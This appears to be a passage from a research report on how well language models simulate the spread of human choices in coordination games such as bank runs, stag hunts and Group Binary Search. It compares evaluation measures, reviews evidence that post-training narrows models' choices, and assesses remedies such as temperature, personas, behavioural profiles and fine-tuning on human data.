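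Rare choices have little effect on this distance. Only 8% of subjects withdrew, so the model that never withdraws scores 0.08, which looks like a close match. Even if a model's probabilities exactly equalled the human shares, chance alone would make 190 draws from it differ from another sample of about 190 human choices by between 0.05 and 0.06 on average. Counting withdrawals shows the difference much more clearly, because a model that withdrew as often as people would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing no withdrawals in 190 draws.

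Total variation distance also ignores the order of the choices. Suppose everyone in a minimum-effort game chooses 5. A model that always chooses 6 and a model that always chooses 1 both score 1, the worst possible value. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's choices would have to move on average to match the human ones, is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. It suits efforts, contributions and prices, but not the two-bank game, whose four options have no natural order.

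Even for ordered options, two models can be at the same Wasserstein distance from the human choices but behave very differently. If half the players choose an effort of 1 and half choose 7, a model that always chooses 4 and a model that always chooses 1 are both at a distance of 3. But the lowest effort in a large group of these players would almost certainly be 1, which only the second model reproduces.

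Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares as ratios. If p is the human share of an option and q is the model's share, the divergence is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all the options. It therefore gives more weight to rare choices that the model misses. If people chose an option that the model never did, q is zero and the divergence is infinite. This would happen for both of the imaginary models that never withdraw, although one is much closer to people's choices than the other.

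A common way to avoid infinite values is to add a small probability to every option in both distributions. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, mix each distribution with 1% of a uniform distribution, and the table uses the same method. The result depends on the amount added. With 0.1% instead of 1%, the divergence for the model that never withdraws rises from 0.26 to 0.51. An empty cell may also occur by chance, since a model that chooses an option 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never choosing it in 50 draws. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

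### Entropy and the Turing test

Entropy measures the spread of a single distribution. It is the sum of −q × log₂(q) over all the options, where q is each option's share of the answers. It is 0 if every answer is the same and 2 bits if four options are equally common. The human figure of 1.36 bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 2.6 options. Like the coordination index, entropy does not depend on which options are popular. The standard deviation of numerical choices has a similar weakness, since it does not show which numbers are popular. In Teo's experiments, the models' relative dispersion was 0.109 for a single combination of settings and 0.179 when answers were pooled, against 0.200 for people. The pooled figure is close to the human one, but the models' answers still clustered around different numbers from people's.

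The "Turing test" compares one random answer from the model with one random human answer. The model wins if its answer is more common among people than the human's answer. The win rate is the sum of qₖ × pₗ over all pairs of options k and l for which pₖ is greater than pₗ.

The best strategy in this test is to give the most common human answer every time. The model that always waits in the Round Bank wins whenever the randomly chosen person did anything else, which is 52% of the time. People playing against each other win 29% of the time, partly because two people often make the same choice and neither wins. So by this measure the model appears more human than people do. Its total variation distance is also 0.52, because both figures equal one minus the most common answer's share when a model always gives that answer. Such a model therefore does better on the Turing test, but worse on total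 variation distance, when people's choices are more varied.

The win rate can also depend heavily on a few subjects. A model that always waited in the Square Bank would win 8% of the time, although 84 people made that choice and 90 waited in the Round Bank. If four of those 90 had chosen the Square Bank instead, this model would have nearly swapped win rates with one that always waited in the Round Bank. Saxena and colleagues also found that win rates varied much more than KL divergence when they resampled their data.

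Mei, Xie and colleagues introduced this use of the test in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), which compared OpenAI's chatbots with people in several classic games. Teo cites the paper as evidence that ChatGPT-4 reproduces human distributions, but a high win rate can't show that. Liang notes that the chatbots' choices varied less than people's and typically had a single peak rather than several.

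### Evidence that models lose spread

Rajan and Ruaño describe their model's choices as smoother than people's because it picked unusual or inferior options less often. "Smoother" here means that the answers gather on fewer options, whereas smoothing a curve usually flattens it. Rajan and Ruaño call this pattern "over-regularization" and expect the model to show too little variety unless a researcher adds random noise or differences between depositors.

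Under low risk, two of the 189 human subjects withdrew from the Round Bank. Whatever the other eleven players did, some other choice would have paid more. A model that works out the payoffs correctly will probably not reproduce these two withdrawals.

Without the model's shares, nobody can say how much spread Rajan and Ruaño's model lost, but other studies include numbers. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard played a trust game. A sender with 12 points could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 to a receiver, who got triple that amount and decided how many points to return. In the one-shot version, people and all three models sent about half their points on average, with no significant difference, but the standard deviation among people was twice that of each model.

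Averages can easily be equal despite a gap of this size. If a model sends 4 and 8 points equally often and people send 0, 4, 8 and 12 points equally often, both average 6 points. But the standard deviation is 2 for the model and about 4.5 for people, and only people ever send nothing or all 12 points.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 492 human decisions came from 82 women in a study of testosterone. Some of the women had received the hormone, which may have affected how much their choices varied. The researchers asked each chatbot to play itself 30 times within one query, so its answers were not independent. The chatbots date from late 2023 and January 2024.

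In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models. In their game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Most models asked for 19 or 20, whereas the 108 people in the original experiment typically asked for 17. Every model's distribution differed significantly from the human one in a test based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. With so many sessions, even a small difference could be significant, but here the models' most common answers differed from people's, and their answers also varied less.

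Newer models still have this problem. Saxena and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, on seven roles from five of the games that Mei and colleagues had used. They sorted the models' answers into ten equal ranges and compared them with human answers. They also tested "decision models", which assign a probability to each option instead of writing an answer.

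The measures ranked decision models and language models in opposite order. The four leading decision models had a significantly smaller Wasserstein distance from people than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. On the Turing test, every language model had a higher win rate than any of the four decision models, and several had a higher win rate than people did.

Saxena and colleagues also compared the decision models with an even spread of answers, and combining the two sets of results allows the same comparison for the language models. GPT-6 Sol's Wasserstein distance from people was about 16 percentage points of the answer range larger than that of an even spread, but its win rate was about 27 points higher. Every language model in the study was likewise worse than an even spread on distance and better on win rate. An even spread does well on distance partly because people's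 answers in some of these games were close to even, so this result does not make random answers a good simulation. However, a researcher could call the same model excellent or worse than random, depending on the measure chosen.

A model whose choices vary less than people's can also exaggerate how strongly people respond to incentives. In another test, Saxena and colleagues used data from job applicants who chose between two work schedules at different wages. As the wage gap grew, the share of people choosing the better-paid job rose gradually, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. If a model does the same in the two-bank game, its withdrawals could stay near zero under low and medium risk and then jump under high risk, whereas people's withdrawals rose with each increase in risk.

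Of these studies, only Rajan and Ruaño's uses a coordination game. In the trust game, a selfish receiver keeps everything whatever the sender does, and in the 11–20 game, each player wants to undercut the other rather than match them. The best numbers for coordination games come from Ballestero and colleagues' focal-point experiment, but its options all paid the same, so there are still few measurements of how much spread current models lose in stag hunts or bank runs.

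### Models that spread too widely

Some models vary their choices more than people do, an error that a test for too little variety would miss. Gao and colleagues found that the exception in the 11–20 game was GPT-3.5, whose answers covered every number and varied more than people's. More recently, two of the decision models that Saxena and colleagues tested, Laya and AnyJev, spread their choices almost evenly in the economic games.

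Variety can also come from the way the researcher presents the options. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests models on matching pennies, which is not a coordination game. When they answered immediately, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed letter 78.4% of the time and Qwen3.8 27B chose it 58.7% of the time. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the first-listed letter 49.9% of the time, but its choices depended on the letters themselves. It chose Z much more often than F, and W much less often.

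If a model's choice depends only on the order of the options, shuffling them will make each option appear equally often in the combined results. In the two-bank game, a model that always chose the first answer on the list would produce the same combined results as the imaginary model that picks evenly. Shuffling is still worthwhile, but the researcher should also compare each option's share within each order before treating the spread as a sign of human-like variety.

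### When one withdrawal decides the outcome

Missing a choice that only 1% of people make may seem harmless. It matters when one person's choice can change the result for a whole group, as in the Round Bank. About half of the twelve subjects in a session chose that bank in the first round, so take a group of six depositors. If a share w of people in the bank withdraw, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one withdrawal among the six is 1 − (1 − w)⁶. The first-round data from Arifovic and colleagues give:

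| Risk level | Withdrew from Round Bank | Chance of at least one withdrawal among six |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 92 (2.2%) | 12% |
| Medium | 7 of 93 (7.5%) | 37% |
| High | 10 of 91 (11.0%) | 50% |

If one of six depositors withdraws, the share withdrawing is 16.7%. That is above f\*, the share beyond which withdrawing earns more than waiting, under both low risk (13.5%) and high risk (6.9%). The single withdrawal cuts the payoff of the five who waited from 200 points to 40 under low risk, and from 225 points to 0 under high risk.

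A model that never withdraws gives withdrawal a probability of zero at every risk level. A simulation using it would also reverse the effect of risk, showing that people who wait earn more when the bank is more fragile. If the five other depositors withdraw at the human rates, a person who waits in the Round Bank earns on average about 183 points under low risk and 126 under high risk. If the other five never withdraw, the averages are 200 and 225.

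Smaller errors matter too. Suppose that, under high risk, a model withdraws from the Round Bank half as often as people do and waits there instead. This adds less than 0.03 to the total variation distance, which is well within sampling noise, but it lowers the chance of at least one withdrawal among six depositors from 50% to 29%. Too much spread makes this chance too high. For the model that picks evenly, half of the Round Bank's depositors withdraw, so the chance of at least one withdrawal is 98% at every risk level.

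The human figures are uncertain because so few subjects withdrew from the Round Bank. For the chance among six, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 38% under low risk and about 30% to 70% under high risk. A model result of 40% under high risk would therefore be consistent with the data, but zero would not.

When a model's choices vary less than people's, the missing variation matters less if the outcome depends on many people. In the low-risk Square Bank, four of six depositors have to withdraw before waiting pays less than withdrawing. About 13% of the human depositors withdrew, so the chance of four or more withdrawals is only 0.4%. A model that never withdraws would therefore be almost right about whether waiting pays. The missing variation matters far more in the minimum-effort game, where the lowest choice sets everyone's payoff. If 5% of people would choose the lowest effort,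 a group of fifteen has a 54% chance of including at least one of them.

A researcher can check for this problem by drawing many groups of the right size from the human choices and from the model's answers, then comparing how often the human and model groups cross the threshold.

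## Finding why spread is lost and trying to restore it

People's choices in a game vary because different people have different habits and because the same person may choose differently when facing the same decision twice. A researcher who wants to restore a model's missing variation needs to know which kind is missing, because a remedy can add the right amount of variation but the wrong kind.

### Variation between people and within one person

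Count withdrawing as 1 and waiting as 0, and let pᵢ be the probability that person i withdraws. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the total variance of the choices is

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures variation within each person, and the variance of pᵢ measures variation between people.

Suppose 10% of depositors always withdraw and 90% always wait. A researcher simulates them with a model that always waits, then corrects it by giving every simulated depositor a 10% chance of withdrawing in each round, regardless of what happened before.

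| | Real depositors | Simulated depositors |
|---|---|---|
| Share withdrawing in any one round | 10% | 10% |
| Variance between people | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance within each person | 0 | 0.09 |
| Withdraw at least once in ten rounds | 10% | 65% |
| Groups of six with no withdrawals in ten rounds | 53% | 0.2% |

In any single round, the simulated distribution of choices matches the real one exactly, so total variation distance, entropy and every other measure of that distribution show no error. But if depositors who leave never return, the real bank loses 10% of its depositors and the simulated one loses 65%.

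The difference does not affect a game that randomly formed groups play only once. The first-round data from the two-bank experiment cannot reveal it either, because each subject made only one such choice. The sixteen stag hunts of Dal Bó and colleagues are more informative, since each subject made sixteen choices before getting any feedback.

A model that receives the same prompt a hundred times assigns the same probabilities to the choices each time, so nothing makes one draw represent a habitually cautious person and the next a bold one. The draws could still represent different people if the model became more likely to withdraw when shown that it had withdrawn before, but the sampling procedure does not guarantee this.

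A model's answers often vary little when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of people and models on cognitive tasks, sampled models at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%, Gemma 4's 14% and Claude Opus's 10%.

### Base and post-trained models in strategic games

Post-training is the main suspected cause of the lost spread, because it rewards answers that human raters approve of, and people often do things that raters would not approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the largest test in games. It compared 120 pairs of open models from 23 families, each pair a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 human decisions.

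The decisions came from four kinds of repeated game. In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide money that lost value each round. In persuasion, a buyer decided for 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's description of a product. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers. The fourth kind consisted of a prisoner's dilemma and a battle of the sexes, each lasting ten rounds.

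For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history so far, then read the probability of each possible answer directly, without sampling. They correlated these probabilities with people's choices, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They also ran two tests without repeated play, one on one-shot games with two options per player and one on choices between lotteries.

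| | Human data | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes, repeated | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **10,050 decisions** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot games | about 93,000 decisions in 2,416 games | 14 | 57 |
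| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, 28–31 people each | 28 | 62 |

The base models' lead in repeated games does not depend on the prompt format. They won about five in six comparisons whether both models received plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. The 235 comparisons exclude pairs in which either model often gave invalid answers or neither predicted people well. With those pairs included, base models won 380 comparisons to 100.

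The size of the base model's advantage, which win counts do not show, varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, its median advantage in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. The battle of the sexes is the only coordination game in the repeated set. The comparisons are also not independent evidence, because many involve closely related models, with Qwen models accounting for 97 of the 235. The people were playing against language models or strategies taken from one, although they did not know this for certain.

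The result reverses when there is no history. Post-trained models won in all twelve types of one-shot game, including stag hunts, by 60 to 11. In the first round of the repeated games, they won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 respectively. This evidence therefore favours the post-trained model for first-round choices in a stag hunt or a bank run.

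Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves models towards textbook solutions, which describe people fairly well in simple one-shot games. Across those games, the correlation with equilibrium predictions was 0.62 for human choices, and averaged 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

This explanation does not work well for stag hunts. In games with several equilibria, the researchers used the one in which players randomise. In the stag hunt at the start of this report, both players choose stag with a probability of two thirds in that equilibrium, and the probability rises as stag becomes riskier. People choose stag less often as it becomes riskier, so closeness to this equilibrium can't explain why post-trained models predicted stag choices better.

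These results also do not show which models have a human-like spread, because a model can greatly exaggerate people's responses and still correlate highly with them, as the rule that always picks the risk-dominant option does.

### How post-training narrows choices

Shapira and colleagues also describe how post-training could reduce spread. A common method rewards approved answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If π₀ is the base model's probability for an answer, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

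new probability ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β).

Suppose that a base model matched the human withdrawal rates in the two-bank game, 8% under low risk and 21% under high risk. If waiting earned a reward one point higher than withdrawing and β were 0.5, training would multiply the odds of waiting by e², or 7.4. Withdrawals would fall to 1.2% and 3.5%, shrinking the difference between the risk levels from 13 percentage points to about 2. Nobody trains chatbots on this game, but a general preference for prudent-sounding answers could have a similar effect.

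In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured the loss of spread directly. They asked models to produce answers with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. In 200 separate queries, GPT-4o answered A every time. The average total variation distance from the requested probabilities was about 0.20 for three base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their post-trained versions.

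OLMo-2's developers released every stage of its training. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after training on tasks with checkable solutions. Rewards for approved answers can't be the whole cause, because the distance had already risen before that training began. More training in general isn't the cause either, because a version of Qwen2.5 that was further trained extensively on code, but not to follow instructions, stayed as close to the requested probabilities as its base model.

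*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* supports the finding with human data, although choosing as people do is a different task from following a stated probability. The paper covers 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses in hundreds of psychology experiments. Post-trained models gave lower probabilities to people's actual responses than base models did, though the average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions. In the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The models' favourite answers also matched people's less often after post-training, which would not have happened if the models had only become more certain of the same answers.

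### Temperature, reasoning and missing histories

A low temperature reduces spread, but raising the temperature may not restore it. In some of the tasks set by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o favoured its top answer over the next one by odds of more than a million to one. Reducing such odds to 70:30 would require a temperature of about 17, but the software allowed at most 2. In a word-association test, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that a hundred people gave an average of 38.4 different first answers per word. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave 33.8 and Qwen gave 2.6.

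The evidence that reasoning causes the loss of spread is weaker. Reasoning can lead a model to the same solution on every query, and *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found a slightly larger loss of fit for models trained to reason, at 0.14 standard deviations. But models that answer immediately also repeat the same answers. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step about the requested probabilities reduced its average distance from them, from 0.52 to 0.43. Telling it to draw a random number first worked less well because the numbers it drew were not random. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of queries.

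A prompt about "a depositor" also leaves out everything that distinguishes one depositor from another. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* found that adding participants' age, gender, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that fuller profiles did improve predictions of individuals' survey answers, with diminishing gains. Those profiles included people's attitudes, which are clearly relevant to other survey questions, whereas age is little help in predicting whether someone will withdraw from the Square Bank.

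### Adding noise

Higher temperatures sometimes narrow the gap between models' choices and people's. In a simulated experiment about ordering stock, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that raising the temperature made Qwen's orders more varied and brought their distribution closer to the human one.

But temperature adds variation wherever the model is uncertain, which may not be where people differ. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) looked at correlations between people's scores on different questionnaires. As the temperature rose above the default, the simulated correlations moved further from the human ones in all three models tested. People's scores are linked because they bring the same traits to each questionnaire, and random noise added separately to each answer can't reproduce that link.

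Raising the temperature can also add variation in treatments where the model already has too much. Suppose a model withdraws 0.1% of the time under low risk and 40% under high risk, while people withdraw 8% and 21% of the time. A temperature of about 2.8 would raise the model's low-risk figure to 8%, but it would also raise its high-risk figure to 46%, further from the human 21%. With two options, a higher temperature always moves both shares towards one half, so it can't correct a model that already withdraws too often but less than half the time.

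Very high temperatures also produce more unusable answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) chose a temperature of 0.9 as a compromise between variety, accuracy and valid answers. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), raising the temperature to as high as 2 changed the format and length of the answers more than the scores they contained.

Varying the prompt is another way to add noise. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o brief demographic descriptions of people and asked it survey questions. In just over half of one set of trials, GPT-4o gave the same answer 50 times in a row to the same description and question. Randomly changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description reduced the average distance from real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. Some of the added variation was realistic, since differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans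 moved closer to the real ones. But the researchers could not explain why reordering the options changed the answers.

They got a better result, a distance of 0.22, by asking the model once for the whole population's distribution of answers. A researcher could do the same for the two-bank game and draw simulated choices from that distribution. But the distribution is only a forecast and doesn't create individuals who persist from round to round, so in later rounds the simulated depositors would have the same fault as those in the table above.

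### Personas and mixtures of models

A persona is a description of a person that the model is told to adopt. It can create individuals that last across rounds if it stays in the prompt. However, it is hard to find personas that make the model vary in the ways people do. Jang and colleagues matched their personas to the actual survey respondents, but this did not bring the model's answers closer to the survey results.

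Mixing several models also creates differences between simulated players, but those differences may be unrelated to the differences between people. When Jang and colleagues asked five other model families for a random number from 1 to 100, their favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. A mixture of these models would have a wider spread than any one of them, but only because each favours a different number.

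With the right weights, a mixture can reproduce human shares exactly. In the four stag hunts from Dal Bó and colleagues, 40%, 47%, 74% and 84% of people chose stag in the first round as it became less risky. A mixture of five players, each of whom always makes the same choice in a given game, can match these shares. One, with a weight of 40%, always chooses stag, and another, with a weight of 16%, never does. The other three switch to stag at the second, third and fourth games, with weights of 7%, 27% and 10%. Because these weights come directly from the human shares, the match is no evidence that the five players resemble people.

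### Behavioural profiles

Na and colleagues built their profiles from what people had done in earlier experiments instead of who they were. They took possible features from the research literature, with 30 for public-goods games, 20 for bargaining and seven for the 11–20 money-request game. A language model then scored each participant from 0 to 10 on every feature for which their record contained direct evidence. A second model played the games with these profiles in its prompt.

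The researchers first used earlier data to find the single feature that most improved the simulation for each game. For public goods, it was how sharply a person cut their contributions after others behaved badly. For bargaining, it was a tendency to propose large packages, and for the 11–20 game, it was sensitivity to payoffs. The researchers then tested the profiles, unchanged, on new participants playing under new rules. On their scale, 0 is the accuracy of an uninformed guess, such as random choice, and 100 is the accuracy expected from another human sample of the same size.

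| | No profile | Best general persona | One feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| 11–20 game | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

These are the strongest results for any remedy that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and they come from data that was not used to choose the profiles. Longer profiles gave no clear benefit. The general personas came from existing collections, and reweighting them to fit the earlier data did not close the gap.

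The 11–20 result has a serious weakness, however, because its score pools games that share a bonus rule. A simulation can therefore get the overall mix of requests right while predicting them in the wrong games. When Na and colleagues scored the requests separately for each set of payoffs, the model did better without a profile, because the profile had restored the spread but put it in the wrong games.

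Profiles can also make results worse in games other than the one they came from. The 11–20 profile scored −68.0 in public-goods games, far worse than using no profile. None of the three game families involves coordination of the kind discussed here, so a researcher simulating depositors would need to build profiles from records of similar coordination games and test them on separate data.

### Training on human choices

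Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by adding a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1 70B and training them on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. The typical probability given to these people's actual choices rose from about 56% with Llama to 64% with Centaur. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments outside its training data.

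Binz and colleagues then let Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices in the prompt. In a task of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, it scored 54.1 on average (standard deviation 2.89), while people scored 52.8 (standard deviation 2.90). In another task, its runs included the same distinct learning styles as people's, as well as mixtures of them. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can reproduce differences between people.

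Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, dispute how well Centaur simulates people. They point out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than generating a whole series. A rule that repeats the person's last choice often predicts well, because people often repeat themselves, but it would never adapt if it had to generate every choice itself. In the same slot-machine task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not when it generated its own choices. Its average score and spread matched people's, which had hidden its failure to respond to the treatment. In a second task, where the better option changed halfway through, Centaur adapted less reliably than the Llama model it was compared with. However, the benchmark in that task was a simple learning model, not people.

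Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the earlier choices. It predicted better with the correct instructions, so it did not ignore them. The first round of a coordination game has no earlier choices, so success in long experiments may not carry over to it.

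*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This objection matters much less for a behavioural prior than for a theory of the mind.

### When an untuned prior becomes a fitted model

Centaur is a fitted model. A model also stops being an untuned prior if researchers use human choices to select its prompt, temperature, personas, mixture weights or profile. Researchers then need to test it on data that did not influence those settings.

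Liang describes the standard procedure in machine learning, which is to fit the model on one part of the data, use a second part to choose between versions, and keep a third for the final test. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) applies a simpler version to temperature, using half of the human respondents to choose the setting and the other half to report the results.

Splitting the respondents guards against overfitting to one sample. This risk is small when the researcher adjusts only one number, and Liang notes that economic models with just a few parameters do not strictly need such a test. The risk grows when the researcher also chooses between dozens of personas and prompts. But testing on new respondents in the same treatment can't show whether a setting works when the payoffs change. In the temperature example above, a setting of 2.8 would pass a test on new low-risk subjects and fail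 badly under high risk. For the two-bank game, it is therefore better to choose the settings using only the low-risk data and test them on the high-risk data.

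## Checking behaviour over repeated rounds

A model can match people's first-round choices and still diverge from their later ones, because from the second round on each player reacts to what the others did. In the stag hunt described at the start, stag has the higher average payoff only if the other player is more than two thirds likely to choose it. If everyone expects the last round's share of stag choices to continue, a group in which 70% choose stag in the first round will all choose it from the second round on, while a group that starts at 60% will all switch to hare. A model that put the first-round share at 60% when the human share was 70% would therefore predict the opposite outcome.

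A model can match the human share of stag choices in the first round exactly and still get later rounds wrong. If its players kept choosing stag 70% of the time whatever the others did, the group would never settle on either equilibrium. This error can't be detected from first-round data, because players have not yet seen any choices to react to.

### Similar starts in the two-bank experiment

First-round choices in the two-bank experiment were broadly similar at every risk level, but 17 of the 32 low- and medium-risk groups converged on a single strategy, while none of the 16 high-risk groups did. Nine of the 17 converged within eight rounds, and the slowest took 27.

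Arifovic and colleagues used a regression to measure how strongly subjects reacted to the previous round. When one more of the five depositors in a subject's own bank withdrew, the bank's share of withdrawals rose by 20 percentage points. After such a rise, the subject's odds of withdrawing in the next round, relative to waiting in the Round Bank, were 2.2 times as high for the Square Bank and 1.7 times as high for the Round Bank.

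High-risk groups had more withdrawals to react to at the start, but they also faced harsher payoffs in every later round, so comparing risk levels can't separate the two effects. Arifovic and colleagues also ran computer simulations, which let them vary the starting choices while keeping the payoffs fixed. Each simulated player had a collection of strategies, occasionally changed some at random, and copied those that would have earned more in the previous round. Lowering the chance of withdrawing from the riskier bank in the first round from 50% to 10% helped prevent runs 25 rounds later. This result depends on the assumed learning rule. However, the simulations matched the human data fairly well when they started from similar choices and the simulated players drew sophisticated inferences about the other bank.

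The human groups also varied under identical payoffs, and feedback may explain part of this. Six of the eight low-risk groups that saw results from both banks converged, compared with two of the eight that saw only their own bank's results. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance.

Rajan and Ruaño's check covers only the first round, so it doesn't show how their model reacts to other people's withdrawals. Such reactions turn a few withdrawals into a bank run.

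### Group Binary Search

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares how people and models play Group Binary Search, a game of up to 15 rounds. Each round, every player submits a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target between 51 and 100. Players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much.

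In this coordination game, players have to fit in with one another instead of making the same choice. With two players and a target of 60, there are 41 equilibria: 10 and 50, 11 and 49, and so on up to 50 and 10.

The human data come from an experiment with 18 groups of 2 to 17 people, which Michael Roberts and Robert Goldstone published in 2011. Each group played ten games. Maini and colleagues recreated the group sizes and targets with copies of four models, and kept each player's earlier guesses and feedback in the prompt. The table covers the games in which players learned the size of the error, and the models reasoned step by step. The "correction" is the typical change in a group's total as a multiple of the last error, so a correction of 1 hits the target exactly.

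| | Solved, 2–3 players | Solved, 4–7 players | Solved, 10–17 players | Correction, 2–3 players | Correction, 4–7 players | Correction, 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 80% | 30% | 0.99 | 1.27 | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100% | 72% | 45% | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 12% | 0% | 1.53 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
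| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 4% | 5% | 1.86 | 1.87 | 1.63 |

In groups of up to seven, both DeepSeek models did about as well as people at solving the games, or slightly better. The corrections show that the models reached their solutions in a different way from people.

If a group corrects its total by c times the error, the next error is (1 − c) times the last one. People's corrections averaged 0.77 across the three group sizes. At that rate, a total that is 40 too high is 9 too high after one round and 2 too high after two. The models' corrections averaged 1.39, including runs without step-by-step reasoning, which would take the same total to 15 too low and then 6 too high. This average overreaction slows a group down but doesn't stop it from reaching the target. At Gemini's large-group rate of 1.80, however, the total would still be off by 16 after four rounds, and at a rate of 2 it would swing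 back and forth forever.

A group can easily overreact when every player is a copy of the same model. If three players have a total that is 15 too low and each adds 15, the new total is 30 too high. Maini and colleagues report that the models corrected more strongly than people in 19 of 21 comparisons, but this was not always an overreaction. In the smallest groups, people corrected too little, and both DeepSeek models came very close to the ideal.

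People and models differed more clearly in how often they switched numbers. In human groups, especially larger ones, fewer players changed their number as the total approached the target. The models changed their numbers in almost every round at first and continued to switch much more often than people until the end. When players knew the size of the error, 4% of people in the smallest groups kept the same number throughout a game, compared with 12% in medium-sized groups and 19% in the largest. The share was zero for every model. Players who keep the same number make the game easier because fewer people then have to coordinate.

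People also improved with practice. For each further game with the same kind of feedback, they needed 0.9 fewer rounds if they knew only the direction of the error and 0.6 fewer if they also knew its size. The models showed no clear improvement under either kind of feedback, and Gemini became slower when it reasoned step by step and knew the size of the error. (Some of the flat results are uninformative, because Maini and colleagues counted every failed game as 15 rounds, so a model that always fails can't show any change.)

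A transcript from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus illustrates this lack of learning. Before its tenth two-player game, the model noted that it had opened every previous game with 25. It worked out that about 38 would be a better guess, but chose 25 again for consistency. If both players open with 25, their total is 50, which is below the lowest possible target.

Knowing the size of the error helped people much more than it helped the models. In the smallest groups, it cut the number of rounds people needed from 9.3 to 4.3. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 improved only from 6.7 to 5.4, while Llama slowed from 7.2 to 10.3.

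Maini and colleagues tried several remedies. Mixing different models in one group added variety but did not improve performance, and the mixed groups solved only 14% of the small-group games in which players were told the size of the error. A prompt advising players to develop a consistent role, and to react less if others were overreacting, had no systematic effect. The researchers then trained another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to keep its previous number more often. Over training, it went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it, and the intermediate versions often solved the most games. The training rewarded the model for keeping its number, not for matching human data, so better coordination does not imply closer resemblance to people.

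The evidence on the largest groups is limited because only four of the 18 human groups had ten or more members. The models date from late 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may react less strongly. Testing a newer model only on its success rate would not show whether it does.

### Taking turns in the battle of the sexes

When people play the battle of the sexes repeatedly, they often take turns, choosing one player's favourite in one round and the other's in the next. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 would do the same over ten rounds when paired with a simple program that alternated between the options.

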